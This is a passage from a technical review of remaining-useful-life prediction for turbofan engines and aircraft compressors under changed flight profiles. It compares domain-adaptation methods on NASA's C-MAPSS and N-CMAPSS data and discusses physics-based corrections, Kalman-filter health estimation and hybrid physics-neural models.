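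The capped forecasts can be used to estimate how much life length differs between the classes. Between 10 and 30 percent of life, the forecast for the long-haul engines stayed at the limit while the true RUL fell by a fifth of a lifetime, and the error grew by 12.9 flights. These engines must therefore have lasted about 64 flights. The whole subset contains 1,101 flights, so the other ten engines must have averaged about 78. In this simulation, flight length affects only when the fault begins, so most of that difference should arise before the onset. Scaled labels that start at the onset, like those of Nejjar and colleagues, therefore probably hide little of the difference in life length in DS03, but they could hide much more of it on real engines.

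A few labelled target engines may help more than better alignment of unlabelled ones. Li and Yairi (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Prediction across Datasets via Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, report that adaptation without target labels remains far behind training on fully labelled target data, and that it fails to transfer knowledge of wear when the source and target data differ strongly. They add some target labels and treat the source labels as noisy estimates of target labels, which they gradually correct during training. For an airline, this would mean waiting until a few long-haul engines have completed their lives. Li and Yairi tested the method between different datasets, on turbofans and on bearings, so it is still unknown how many completed long-haul lives would close the rest of the gap.

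## Comparisons of adaptation methods across simulated engine groups

Few experiments transfer a model between flight classes, but many transfer one between the subsets of NASA's simulated C-MAPSS data. The four subsets allow 12 transfers, since each can serve as the source for the other three.

The four C-MAPSS engine groups differ in flight conditions and faults. FD001 and FD003 have one flight condition, while FD002 and FD004 have six. Only the high-pressure compressor fails in FD001 and FD002, but FD003 and FD004 also include fan faults. Transfers between the groups only partly test a change of flight profile, such as an airline moving engines to longer routes. In real flights, conditions vary continuously instead of jumping among six fixed settings. The most relevant results come from the four transfers that change the number of conditions but keep the faults the same: FD001 to FD002,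 FD003 to FD004, and the reverse of each.

### Scaling can matter more than adaptation

da Costa, Akçay and colleagues (2019), in *Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction via Deep Domain Adaptation*, adapted an LSTM in all 12 transfers with DANN, the adversarial method that Nejjar and colleagues later applied to flight classes. The network received windows of up to 30 flights containing all 21 sensors and the three operating settings. Training capped RUL at 125 flights, and each result is an average over ten runs. Adaptation lowered the RMSE in 11 of the 12 transfers, in four of them by more than 75 percent.

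These gains look large because the unadapted network performed so poorly. When it was trained on FD004 and tested on FD001, its RMSE was 188 flights. If true RUL lies between 0 and 125, predicting 62.5 for every engine would never be wrong by more than 62.5 flights. The unadapted network's RMSE exceeded 62.5 flights in eight transfers, the same eight in which the number of flight conditions changes.

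The scaling is the likely cause. da Costa and colleagues rescaled each sensor to run from 0 to 1 within a whole subset:

$$x' = \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that flight conditions can change a temperature by 190 degrees and a lifetime of wear can change it by 10. With six conditions, the readings span 200 degrees, so a lifetime of wear moves the scaled reading by 0.05. With one condition, they span 10 degrees, so the same wear moves the scaled reading by 1. If a network is trained on six conditions and then applied to one, the change caused by ordinary wear is twenty times larger than in its training data. The researchers chose this scaling partly to make the subsets differ more, because the original data seemed too similar for adaptation to be worthwhile.

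In *Adversarial Transfer Learning for Machine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2020), Ragab, Chen and colleagues instead scaled each sensor separately within each flight condition. Their method, ADARUL, first trains on the source alone, whereas DANN learns to predict RUL and to make the engine groups indistinguishable at the same time. ADARUL then copies the feature extractor and trains only the copy, against a discriminator, until target features resemble source features. The part that turns features into an RUL stays fixed.

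The table averages the RMSE of both studies over two kinds of transfer.

| Transfers | da Costa and colleagues, unadapted | da Costa and colleagues, adapted | Ragab and colleagues, unadapted | Ragab and colleagues, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of conditions (4) | 39.9 | 33.6 | 37.2 | 30.7 |
| Different number of conditions (8) | 118.7 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 25.1 |
| All 12 | 92.4 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 26.9 |

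The two unadapted networks had similar errors when the number of conditions stayed the same. When the number changed, the network with separate scaling had less than a quarter of the other's error. The studies also used different sensors and network sizes, but those differences should have affected both kinds of transfer. Over all 12 transfers, Ragab and colleagues' unadapted network did better than da Costa and colleagues' adapted one. Adapting the Ragab network reduced its error by only another four flights. An airline should therefore correct its readings for flight conditions before judging whether adaptation is worthwhile.

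### Eight methods on one network

Wang and colleagues compared eight adaptation methods using the same three-layer convolutional network, running each method five times per transfer. They also tested the network without adaptation. They reported average errors but not how much the runs varied, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret.

Four of the methods match statistics of the source and target features. DDC reduces the same kind of kernel distance as MK-MMD, Deep CORAL matches how pairs of features vary together, HoMM matches higher-order statistics, and AdvSKM learns its kernel by adversarial training. The other four methods, DANN, ADARUL, CADA and ConsDANN, train against a discriminator.

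CADA comes from Ragab, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Machine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*. Alignment can make target features look like source features by discarding information about the target engine, and CADA adds a penalty for this. Let $f$ be the features of a target window and $x_k$ the readings at flight $k$ in that window. The penalty is

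$$-\log \frac{e^{\varphi_k(x_k, f)}}{\sum_j e^{\varphi_k(x_j, f)}},$$

where $\varphi_k$ is a learned measure of how well readings fit the features, and $j$ runs over all flights in the window. The penalty is small only if the features make it possible to pick out the right readings for flight $k$. If the features contain no information about a window of 30 flights, the best achievable average is $\log 30 \approx 3.4$.

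Siahpour, Li and Lee designed ConsDANN for target engines that have not yet worn much. According to Wang and colleagues, the network first learns from the source data what slight and severe wear look like. During alignment, a consistency term keeps the features close to what the network learned in that first stage.

The table gives the average RMSE. For C-MAPSS it also separates the transfers that keep the same faults from those that change them.

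| Method | C-MAPSS, all 12 | Same faults (4) | Different faults (8) | N-CMAPSS, all 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.41 | 19.35 | 44.95 | 23.98 |
| DDC | 22.89 | 17.81 | 25.44 | 17.55 |
| Deep CORAL | 29.13 | 21.94 | 32.73 | 19.71 |
| HoMM | 40.95 | 22.41 | 50.22 | 20.03 |
| DANN | 26.71 | 21.86 | 29.14 | 16.25 |
| AdvSKM | 28.08 | 21.24 | 31.51 | 17.88 |
| ConsDANN | 22.06 | 20.49 | 22.85 | 15.75 |
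| ADARUL | 22.59 | 19.13 | 24.32 | 20.26 |
| CADA | 21.90 | 20.17 | 22.77 | 19.85 |

On C-MAPSS, CADA cut the average error from 36.41 to 21.90 flights, and all of that gain came from transfers between different faults. In the four transfers where only the flight conditions changed, CADA's error was slightly higher than with no adaptation. Only DDC and ADARUL improved on the unadapted network in those transfers, by 1.5 and 0.2 flights.

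This part of the benchmark most closely resembles a change of route, and it gives little support for adaptation, perhaps because there was little error left to remove. Without adaptation, the error was 19 flights, not far above the 11 to 15 flights of good models trained on the target itself. Real flight profiles could leave more error to correct, because an engineer can't sort their readings into six clearly separate groups.

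The benchmark has no network trained on target labels, so it does not show how much of the avoidable error each method removed. If such a network had an RMSE of 11 to 15 flights, CADA would have removed roughly 57 to 68 percent of the avoidable error on C-MAPSS. This estimate is rough because the RMSE range comes from other networks, some of them larger.

### Rankings change with the data and the measure

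The N-CMAPSS part of the benchmark uses three subsets, DS01 to DS03. ConsDANN had the lowest average error on them, 15.75 flights, compared with 23.98 without adaptation. CADA, which had the best average rank on C-MAPSS, tied for sixth of nine on N-CMAPSS. Plain DANN came second, a higher rank than it had on C-MAPSS.

CADA's RMSE was 7.2 flights when adapting from DS03 to DS02, half that of the next best method, but 29.1 when adapting from DS01 to DS02, worse than the 25.9 without adaptation. Both comparisons used the same three test engines. The three subsets have only 13 test engines in total, so one unusual engine can change the methods' ranking.

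The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. By the NASA score, CADA had the best average rank on N-CMAPSS but only the seventh-lowest average score, because it did very badly in two transfers. On C-MAPSS, the unadapted network's average score was 4,474, against 18 for CADA, but two transfers account for 96 percent of the 4,474. One of them, FD003 to FD001, had a score of 35,936. A single engine could explain nearly all of that score, because one forecast that is 151 flights late adds about 36,000 to the average over the 100 test engines of FD001.

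These rankings don't show whether the predictions are good enough to use. The engines in DS03 last about 73 flights on average, and simply counting down from 73 for each test engine in DS02 would give an RMSE of about 9 flights. When adapted from DS03 to DS02, every method except CADA did worse, with errors between 14.6 and 20.7 flights. Counting down would be much less useful on a real fleet, but the comparison shows that most of these networks had not learned even the typical length of an engine's life.

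### When adaptation raises the error

Negative transfer, where adaptation raises the prediction error, was common in the benchmark. On C-MAPSS, adaptation raised the error in 21 of 32 results (eight methods on four transfers) between groups with the same faults, but in only 9 of 64 results between groups with different faults. HoMM accounted for seven of those nine. On N-CMAPSS, adaptation raised the error in 12 of 48 results.

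From DS01 to DS03, every adaptation method did worse than the unadapted network, with RMSEs of 9.9 to 12.2 flights compared with 9.4. From FD001 to FD002, seven methods did worse than the unadapted network's 17.20, and only DDC did better, at 16.02.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Alignment has little to correct if the two groups already have similar readings, and it may also fit noise in the target data. The first explanation is consistent with the result for the transfer from medium- to long-haul engines, where the features were almost indistinguishable and adaptation barely changed the error.

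But similarity alone can't explain the results for DS01 and DS03. Two sets of readings are equally similar whichever one is the source, yet adaptation increases the error from DS01 to DS03 and greatly reduces it from DS03 to DS01. In the latter direction, the unadapted error was 36.5 flights, the highest of the six transfers, and DANN and ConsDANN cut it by more than half. Checking how well a classifier can tell the two groups apart would give the same result in both directions. The check takes little effort and is still worth doing, but an airline can't rely on it alone.

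Whether negative transfer occurs between two groups also depends on the network and how the data are prepared. Da Costa and colleagues found it only from FD004 to FD002, where adaptation raised the error from 20.9 to 24.9 flights. In the benchmark, the error without adaptation for the same pair was 40.5 flights, and every method lowered it.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as how strongly to weight alignment against accuracy on source engines. Wang and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest error on source engines held back from training, because an airline without target labels can't choose them the best way, by comparing errors on target engines.

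An airline could select a network by its source error, but source error is a poor guide to target error. A network trained only to fit the source data, with no alignment, may well have the lowest source error. da Costa and colleagues also selected by source error, and they noticed that results tended to be better when the discriminator did no better than chance. Checking the discriminator's accuracy is a sensible second test, although a network that had matched worn engines with healthy ones would also pass it.

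The choice of settings may explain some of the difference between the benchmark and earlier results. When Ragab and colleagues introduced CADA, they reported that it had the lowest error in all 12 C-MAPSS transfers, on average more than 21 percent below the next best method. In the benchmark, CADA was best in five transfers, and its average lead over ConsDANN was 0.16 flights. Ragab and colleagues used a different alignment weight and number of layers for different transfers, and they appear to have chosen them by looking at target errors. They also used a recurrent network instead of a convolutional one, which may explain some of the difference too. Four of CADA's developers also worked on the benchmark, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to have caused its smaller lead.

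These source-selected results may understate how well each method could perform with ideal settings, but they are more useful to an airline, which could not find those settings either.

### Target engines that have not worn out yet

In C-MAPSS experiments such as those of Ragab and colleagues, alignment uses target training engines that ran to failure, which means the target readings cover every stage of wear. A young long-route fleet has no readings from the later stages of wear, so alignment can match its healthy engines with worn ones from the source.

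The usual remedy is to match data from similar stages of wear. Wang and colleagues describe methods that divide an engine's life into a healthy stage and a worn stage. In one, healthy features must coincide in both groups, while worn features only have to move away from the healthy ones in the same direction. Other methods find the flight where wear first becomes visible and align the groups from there, or divide the engine's life into more than two segments.

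All of these methods require an estimate of how worn each target engine is, which is close to what the model is supposed to predict. Some use the unadapted model's forecasts as provisional labels, which may work when the model is already fairly accurate. Between C-MAPSS groups with different faults, however, the unadapted model's average error was 45 flights. If each stage covered 25 flights, it would often assign an engine to the wrong stage.

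*Target-specific Adaptation and Consistent Degradation Alignment for Cross-Domain Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) criticises earlier adversarial methods for ignoring differences between stages of wear. In *Evidential Domain Adaptation for Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Incomplete Degradation* (2026), Hou, Ragab and colleagues match both these stages and the model's uncertainty about its forecasts. They argue that matching features alone is not enough because engines at the same stage can show different patterns of wear under different conditions. They tested the method on C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS.

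An engine manufacturer may also be unwilling to share its source data with an airline. *Source-free Calibrated Uncertainty for RUL Adaptation with incomplete degradation* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for adapting a trained model when the source data are unavailable and the target engines' records stop early. This setting is closer to an airline's situation than the benchmark is, but it is also harder because the method can't draw examples of severe wear from the source data.

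*CycleGAN-based Data Augmentation for Enhanced Remaining Useful Life Prediction* generates artificial target data with a CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert examples from one group to resemble those from another, and reports better accuracy on C-MAPSS targets. If all the target engines are healthy, though, such a network could learn to turn the readings of worn source engines into healthy-looking ones. A model trained on those readings with the original labels would learn to predict that healthy engines are about to fail.

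### A few labelled engines and more than one source

Once some target engines have reached the end of their lives, the airline can fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on data from those engines. Wang and colleagues trace this approach for turbofans to *Transfer Learning with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2018), which fine-tuned a recurrent network. A later method they describe gives extra weight to the examples that the network predicts worst. With very few engines, this could cause the network to fit the peculiarities of one of them.

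Labelled engines are useful for testing a model even if the airline does not train on them. All eight methods made forecasts worse when adapting from DS01 to DS03, and an airline without labels would have had no way to discover this. With complete life records from a few engines, it could compare the adapted and unadapted models directly and choose settings by their error in predicting remaining life. The semi-supervised method of Li and Yairi uses target labels for training, so the airline would need to keep some labelled engines aside to check the result.

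An airline may also have several sources, such as a short-haul fleet in a hot climate and another in a cold one. Du and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues review, align each source with the target separately. Their network has one part shared by all source-target pairs and another specific to each source. A further penalty pushes the versions of the network for different sources to predict the same RUL for a target engine.

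Agreement between forecasts from different source fleets is reassuring only if the fleets differ in the flight conditions that affect wear. If both fleets fly short routes, their forecasts can match without accounting for the extra wear from long flights.

### Keeping information about flight conditions

A forecast depends on information about flight length, so several methods are designed to limit what alignment removes. CADA uses its extra penalty for this. Others require the network to reconstruct the original readings from its features, which can preserve noise along with useful information.

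Comparing CADA with ADARUL in the benchmark gives a rough test of CADA's penalty, because ADARUL uses the same two-step adversarial training without the penalty. CADA had the lower error in 8 of the 18 transfers, 6 on C-MAPSS and 2 on N-CMAPSS. Its average error on C-MAPSS was slightly lower, but ADARUL would have been ahead without one transfer, FD003 to FD002, where CADA's error was 17 flights lower. In their own experiments, Ragab and colleagues found that the penalty helped in most cases, so the evidence is mixed.

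Part of the difficulty may be that the penalty preserves information about the readings in general, not specifically about how long the engine flies or how hard it works. Chen and Zio try to capture working conditions more directly by using separate features for them, but the benchmark does not include their method.

Pretrained time-series models might learn such relationships from a wide range of machines before they are given any engine data. Wang and colleagues suggest them for future research but did not test any. They point out that these models usually forecast the next values of a series, whereas RUL prediction has to forecast when a failure will occur under changing conditions. For example, a model could accurately predict tomorrow's exhaust temperature but have no basis for estimating how many flights the engine has left.

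## Experiments that add engine physics to learned models

Alignment trains a network to make source and target features look alike, regardless of why they differ. Engineers can instead use engine physics to remove the effect of flight conditions from the readings, then train the network on the corrected readings. This suits a young fleet because the correction doesn't depend on how worn the target engines are.

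### Correcting readings to a standard day

The simplest correction divides a temperature $T$ inside the engine by the relative temperature of the incoming air:

$$T_{\text{corr}} = \frac{T}{\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{T_{\text{inlet}}}{288.15\ \text{K}}.$$

The reference of 288.15 K is 15 °C, the temperature of a "standard day" at sea level. Suppose an engine's exhaust temperature is 900 K when the inlet air is at 30 °C. Then $\theta$ is 1.052 and the corrected temperature is about 855 K. With inlet air at 0 °C, the same engine's exhaust would be at about 811 K, which also corrects to about 855 K.

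Weather alone has changed the exhaust gas temperature (EGT) reading by 89 K. *Test-cell & On-wing Turbofan Performance Comparison at KLM Engine Services* (Röell, 2019) gives EGT margins between 15 and 80 °C for KLM's CF6-80C2 engines, a range of 65 K, so the difference between a hot and a cold day can exceed the difference between the best and worst engines in a fleet.

Dividing by $\theta$ works because the flow through a compressor or turbine keeps the same pattern as long as the air and the blades move at the same fractions of the speed of sound. The ratios of temperatures and pressures along the engine then stay the same, so inlet air that is 11 percent hotter (in kelvin) makes the exhaust 11 percent hotter. The speed of sound grows with the square root of temperature, so the corrected fan speed is $N/\sqrt{\theta}$. The two exhaust readings are comparable only if this value is the same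 on both days, so the fan must turn about 5 percent faster on the hotter day. If the pilot chooses a different thrust, the airline also has to correct for throttle setting.

The theory also assumes that the air's properties and the engine's geometry stay constant, but humidity alters the air and heat expands the metal. Engineers therefore often replace $\theta$ with $\theta^a$ and choose the exponent $a$ to fit measurements or a computer model of the engine, as *Model Based Gas Turbine Parameter Corrections* (2003) describes. Small errors in the exponent matter, since dividing by $\theta$ in the example would leave a false difference of about 9 K between the two days if the right exponent were 0.9 instead of 1.

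In take-off data from another KLM fleet, the CF6-80E1 engines, Röell also found that the EGT margin still varied with fan speed, air temperature and humidity after the manufacturer's official corrections. The variation differed between engines, so a single correction table for all of them can't account for it. Simulations suggested that wear was one reason, since a worn engine responds to a hot day differently from a new one.

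Corrections fitted to each engine reduced the scatter in the margin by 27.5 percent on average. They also lowered the average margin by 13 °C, because the official corrections had overestimated it. That is a large change for a fleet whose margins ranged from −6 to 33 °C. The thesis supports fitting corrections to each engine, but Röell didn't predict remaining life, so it doesn't show how much they would improve a forecast.

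### Comparing each reading with a healthy engine

Scaling within operating regimes, which uses a separate mean and standard deviation for each set of flight conditions, needs no physics formula. It worked well in the C-MAPSS transfers because the data contain exactly six conditions. Real flights don't fall into such groups. Dividing altitude, speed, throttle and air temperature into ten ranges each would create 10,000 groups, many of them empty. Wider groups leave in much of the variation caused by flight conditions. In the data of *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, surge margin varied within a regime about as much as wear changed it over thousands of flight hours.

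Long routes may also include flight conditions that no short-route engine flew in, so the source data have no mean for those conditions. Taking the mean from the target engines instead would introduce the same error as adaptive batch normalisation, which counts a young fleet's low wear as an effect of its flight conditions.

A better reference is the reading that a healthy engine would give under the same conditions. Turney and Halasz, in *Contextual Normalization Applied to Aircraft Gas Turbine Engine Diagnosis*, estimated it from data. They made the mean and standard deviation continuous functions of the weather,

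$$z = \frac{x - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)},$$

and fitted both to 16 runs of a healthy engine. A large positive or negative $z$ then means that the reading is unusual for a healthy engine in that weather.

One test of this scaling used a real J85 fighter engine in which technicians had deliberately created seven kinds of fault. The algorithm learned from runs in a warm October and diagnosed runs in a colder November, then did the reverse. In one matched comparison, scaling the readings raised the score from 22.0 percent to 53.4 percent. The best version reached 63.8 percent, while random guessing would get 12.5 percent.

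The result is encouraging, but Turney and Halasz chose the algorithm's settings by their scores in these same tests. They also used only one engine, and recognising a fault is easier than predicting when it will end the engine's life. The algorithm had to recognise faults in unfamiliar weather, but it didn't have to estimate how a healthy engine behaves in that weather because the healthy runs covered a wide range of conditions.

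An airline can often meet that requirement by putting new engines on its long routes. Their early flights show how healthy engines behave there, years before any of them wears out. Suppose wear in the long-route fleet of the invented engine ($x = 600 + 2w + 10u$) ranges from 0 to 2, so its readings range from 610 to 614. A new engine on those routes reads 610. Subtracting 610 from the readings leaves 0 to 4, and dividing by 2 gives the correct wear.

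The method fails if the airline moves used engines to the long routes and treats their first flights there as healthy. An engine with a wear of 5 reads 620 on its first long flight, and if that reading becomes its reference, its estimated wear is 0. The first flights after an overhaul are also a poor reference, because Röell found that the EGT margin drops quickly over roughly the first ten, while the new seals wear in.

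A thermodynamic engine model can replace the healthy flights. The residual, $x - F(c, \text{healthy})$, is the actual reading minus the model's prediction for a healthy engine under the same conditions. Rinehart and Simon (2015), in *An Integrated Architecture for Aircraft Engine Performance Monitoring and Fault Diagnostics*, used residuals to detect faults in data from an engine test, including while the engine was changing speed. But if wear changes how an engine responds to flight conditions, as Röell found, the residual still depends partly on those conditions.

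### Estimating wear that no sensor measures

Engineers can avoid this problem by estimating the wear itself. They give the engine model adjustable health parameters $h$, such as the efficiency of the high-pressure turbine, and search for the values at which the model reproduces the readings:

$$x \approx F(c, h).$$

The model takes the flight conditions $c$ as input, so its estimate of $h$ should be the same on short and long flights if the model is accurate.

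Often more than one combination of component wear fits the same sensor reading. Suppose a sensor's reading rises by $2a + 3b$, where $a$ is wear in the compressor and $b$ is wear in the turbine. A rise of 6 could mean $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, or $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. A second sensor helps only if it responds to the two kinds of wear in different proportions.

Previous flights also help, because wear usually changes slowly. The usual tool for using them is the Kalman filter, which updates its estimate with each new reading:

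$$\hat{h}_{\text{new}} = \hat{h}_{\text{old}} + K\left(x - F(c, \hat{h}_{\text{old}})\right).$$

If the model's prediction matches the reading, the estimate doesn't change. Otherwise, the gain $K$ determines how far to adjust each health parameter. The gain should be small when the sensors are noisy, so that one odd reading isn't mistaken for sudden wear. An "unscented" filter runs the engine model at several points around the current estimate because the model's equations are nonlinear.

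Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation*, tested how well this works in a simulation that engineers from the engine maker Safran helped design. They generated more than 500 engine histories with changing rates of wear and repairs that undid 60 to 80 percent of the damage. The task was to recover ten health parameters from seven sensors.

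The unscented filter had the lowest average RMSE, about 10 percent lower than that of a recurrent network trained on the true values. Its percentage error still averaged 15 percent, ranging from 3 percent for the easiest parameter to 35 percent for the airflow of the low-pressure compressor, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the fan. The filter's estimates also drifted over time and tracked the effects of repairs poorly. These problems occurred even though the filter used the simulator that had produced the data, so its engine model was exact.

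### Feeding the estimates to a neural network

Health parameters describe an engine's present condition, but an airline needs to know how many flights the engine has left. In *Fusing physics-based and deep learning models for prognostics*, Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) therefore used these parameters as extra inputs to a neural network that predicts the number of flights left.

The study used an earlier version of the N-CMAPSS subset DS02, which has six training engines and three test engines. The network without physics received 20 inputs, all flight conditions or sensor readings. The hybrid version received 30 more. Three of these were health parameters estimated by an unscented Kalman filter: the efficiency of each turbine and the airflow through the low-pressure turbine. The others were smoothed sensor values and quantities that the engine model can calculate but no sensor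 measures, such as airflow inside the engine.

The extra inputs helped all three types of network. The RMSE fell from 7.89 to 4.22 flights in a simple feed-forward network, from 5.02 to 4.40 in an LSTM and from 4.95 to 4.14 in a convolutional network. The feed-forward network, which handles one moment at a time and so can't smooth the readings itself, improved most. The test setup favoured the versions without physics, because Arias Chao and colleagues had sized each network for the sensor data alone.

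They also measured the prediction horizon, the number of flights left before the end of life when the error falls below five flights and stays there. With the convolutional network, the average horizon rose from about 16 flights to 37, which they reported as a 127 percent increase.

| Test engine | Its flights, compared with those in training | Horizon, sensors only | Horizon, with physics | Flights from fault to end |
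|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | similar | 11 | 31 | 40 |
| 14 | shorter and lower | 15 | 43 | 40 |
| 15 | shorter and lower | 24 | 37 | 43 |

Two of the test engines flew outside the usual training conditions, so this is partly a test of changed flight profiles. But little in the table suggests that the gain came from handling that change. Engine 11, which flew within those conditions, gained 20 flights of warning, while the other two gained 28 and 13. Without the physical inputs, Engine 11 even had the shortest horizon. The inputs improved the forecasts for all three engines, but three engines are too few to show whether the inputs help more when flight profiles change.

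When the models included engine physics, their forecasts became reliable at about the time the fault began. In this simulation, that time nearly determines the remaining life. Much of the longer prediction horizon may therefore come from detecting the start of the fault, which should be easier with the health parameters than with the raw readings. The time from fault to failure is unlikely to be so regular in real engines.

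The hybrid network also needed less training data. When Arias Chao and colleagues removed three of the six training engines, the RMSE of the sensor-only convolutional network rose from 4.95 to 5.97 flights, while the hybrid's rose only from 4.14 to 4.22. The hybrid trained on three engines was therefore more accurate than the sensor-only network trained on six. This could save an airline years of waiting for complete engine lives. However, the three engines they kept had the same combination of faults as the test engines, and the three they removed had a different one. Removing engines that shared the test engines' faults would probably have increased the error more.

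In another test, they replaced the filter's estimates with the true values. Even with perfect knowledge of the present wear, the RMSE was again 4.14 flights, so the filter was already accurate enough for this purpose. Estimation was easier here than in the study by Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, because the filter estimated three parameters from 16 sensors instead of ten from seven, and those three were the ones the faults affected.

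On the older C-MAPSS subset FD002, the convolutional network's RMSE fell from 19.5 to 16.0 flights. More than half of this improvement came from columns already in the dataset, such as corrected fan speed. Many ordinary C-MAPSS models therefore use some engine physics, even though they aren't described that way. Like other tests within FD002, this one doesn't involve a change of route.

### Building physics into the network

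Physics can also shape the network instead of its inputs. A physics-informed network has an extra penalty in its training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_y + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{phys}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the RUL error and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{phys}}$ grows when the output breaks a physical rule. For example, the penalty could apply whenever estimated wear decreases between two flights with no repair. Such a rule is as valid on long routes as on short ones, but it is weak, because many wrong forecasts also obey it.

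Other designs use the engine's structure. A graph network passes information between sensors only along the links that connect them. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes a gas turbine network by Cheng and colleagues that takes some of its links from the equations of the compressor, combustor and turbine, and others from correlations in the data. Removing parts of the design made the network less accurate, which suggests that the structure helps. But the network sorts engines into stages of health and doesn't predict their remaining life.

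Several models of this kind from 2025 and 2026 have very good scores on C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS, according to *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*. Those scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new routes, because the standard tests use engines that fly much like the training engines. The paper adds that a graph learned from real flight data may mostly reflect how sensors respond together to throttle and altitude rather than to wear. It tests its own model, which uses two physics-based features (the current level of health and the rate of decline so far), on other aircraft and other mounting positions.

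### When the engine model is wrong or unavailable

An engine model that is accurate when the engine is new can become less accurate over the years. Volponi and Brotherton (2008), in *Empirical Tuning of an On-Board Gas Turbine Engine Model*, list replaced hardware and changed cooling flows among the causes, and warn that the resulting health estimates are often misleading. To correct this, they tune the model to the individual engine with measured data. It matters when the tuning is done, because tuning the model to an already worn engine would make that wear part of the model's healthy baseline.

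Arias Chao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong estimates by shifting the health parameters by up to 50 percent. The RMSE rose to between 4.66 and 4.77 flights, still slightly lower than without physics. They point out that this robustness requires the modelling error to be the same in training and test engines, so that the network can learn to compensate for it. A change of route could mean the error is no longer the same. If the network is trained on short flights and tested on long ones, and the physics model is accurate at the altitudes of the short flights but slightly wrong at those of the long ones, the error appears only in the test data, where the network can mistake it for wear.

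Simulated experiments hardly test how well adding engine physics would work on real engines. The engine model used by Arias Chao and colleagues was a neural network trained on output from C-MAPSS, the same program that simulated the engines' lives. The network only approximated C-MAPSS, so the test wasn't circular, but the two shared the same physics. An engine maker's model of a real engine will have errors in the physics itself, which this test didn't include. Studies of real engines by Röell and by Turney and Halasz show that better corrections help with monitoring and diagnosis, but neither study used them to forecast remaining life.

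Researchers can also use measurements to correct a physical model's estimates. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* describes how Ellis and colleagues estimated the length of cracks in rotor blades from the blades' vibration frequencies. They took a first estimate from a physical model and corrected it using crack lengths measured during routine maintenance. The combination did better than the physical model alone and better than several models that used only data. Airlines already inspect their engines, so they could use measurements from those inspections in a similar way.

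Many airlines don't have access to the manufacturer's engine model. Some can build their own. KLM's workshop developed a model of the CF6-80C2 with a general simulation program, and Röell used it. An airline without a model can still estimate what a healthy engine's readings would be from measurements of healthy engines, as Turney and Halasz did with an engine in a test cell.

### Accurate wear estimates don't give the rate of wear

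An engine model of this kind calculates what a worn engine's sensors would read, but predicting how fast the engine wears would require a separate damage model for creep, fatigue or fouling. Arias Chao and colleagues leave damage models out and assume that future flights will resemble past ones, so their forecast would miss faster wear on new routes even if its wear estimates were perfect. The compressor study found that differences in lifespan were the main reason its forecasts failed on other parts of the fleet.

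As Arias Chao and colleagues suggest, an engine model can generate more training data by simulating readings for flights that no source engine made. A network would learn from this data what readings a worn engine produces on a six-hour flight, but not how many more such flights the engine can make.

The airline can measure the new wear rate by tracking the health parameters over time, but this is slow. Suppose an engine would last 9,000 flights on short routes and 4,500 on long ones, and each wear estimate may be off by 5 percent of the wear that ends the engine's life. Calculating a rate requires the difference between two estimates, which may be off by 10 percent. The extra wear from long flights exceeds this error only after 900 flights, or almost two years at 500 flights a year. Averaging over many flights would shorten the wait if the errors are random, but not if the estimates drift,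 as they did with the filter that Leyli-Abadi and colleagues tested.

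## Evidence from aircraft in service

Measuring the wear rate on a new route can take an airline years, so a method that needs only data from the early part of a component's life would be useful. In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) tried such a method on 18 complete service records from a commercial fleet.

The records come from air compressors, not whole engines. These are separate units that supply air for the cabin and anti-icing. They have no combustor or turbine, so the study contains no evidence about hot turbine blades or exhaust temperature. But the data come from ordinary airline flights with varied routes, loads and weather, and cover each unit from its entry into service to its removal.

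### Finding wear in noisy flight data

The aircraft recorded many quantities more than once a second. Zhang, Prakash and Tang scored each quantity by how much of the variation in the data it explained, how steadily it moved in one direction, and how closely it followed accumulated flight hours. The last criterion made up half the score. Surge margin had clearly the highest score.

They kept only the readings from climb and cruise, when the compressor runs fast. It then operates closest to the point where its airflow breaks down, and wear has the most visible effect on the margin. They averaged these readings over windows of flight hours to smooth out differences between flights. If $S(t)$ is the average surge margin after $t$ flight hours and $S_0$ is its value in the first window, the two wear features are

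$$f_A = \frac{S(t)}{t}, \qquad f_B = \frac{S_0 - S(t)}{t}.$$

$f_A$ is the current margin divided by the hours flown, and $f_B$ is the average margin lost per hour. A hypothetical compressor that started with a margin of 20 percent and has 16 percent left after 4,000 hours has $f_A = 0.004$ and $f_B = 0.001$.

Zhang, Prakash and Tang withheld the raw number of flight hours so that the model couldn't count down from a typical lifetime. But the two features add up to $S_0/t$, so if units start with similar margins, a model that receives both can still infer a unit's age.

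### Why a fixed age scale fails

The model receives age as two pairs of sine and cosine waves. The first pair, with period $T_1$, marks a position within that period, like the hand of a clock. The second pair has a shorter period, $T_2$, and adds detail.

If the main period is 6,600 hours and the shorter one is a quarter of that, a compressor that has flown 8,000 hours has exactly the same wave values as one that has flown 1,400, so an old unit looks almost new. A much longer period causes a different problem, because long-lived units reach wave values that no training unit reached. Zhang, Prakash and Tang give only this second explanation. In their largest test, however, the fixed period was the average training lifetime, so the waves of long-lived units must have started to repeat.

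Their remedy is to replace the fixed period with each unit's estimated lifetime. If the straight line through the early surge margins is $S(t) \approx a + bt$, it reaches the usual removal level at

$$\hat{T} = \frac{r S_0 - a}{b}.$$

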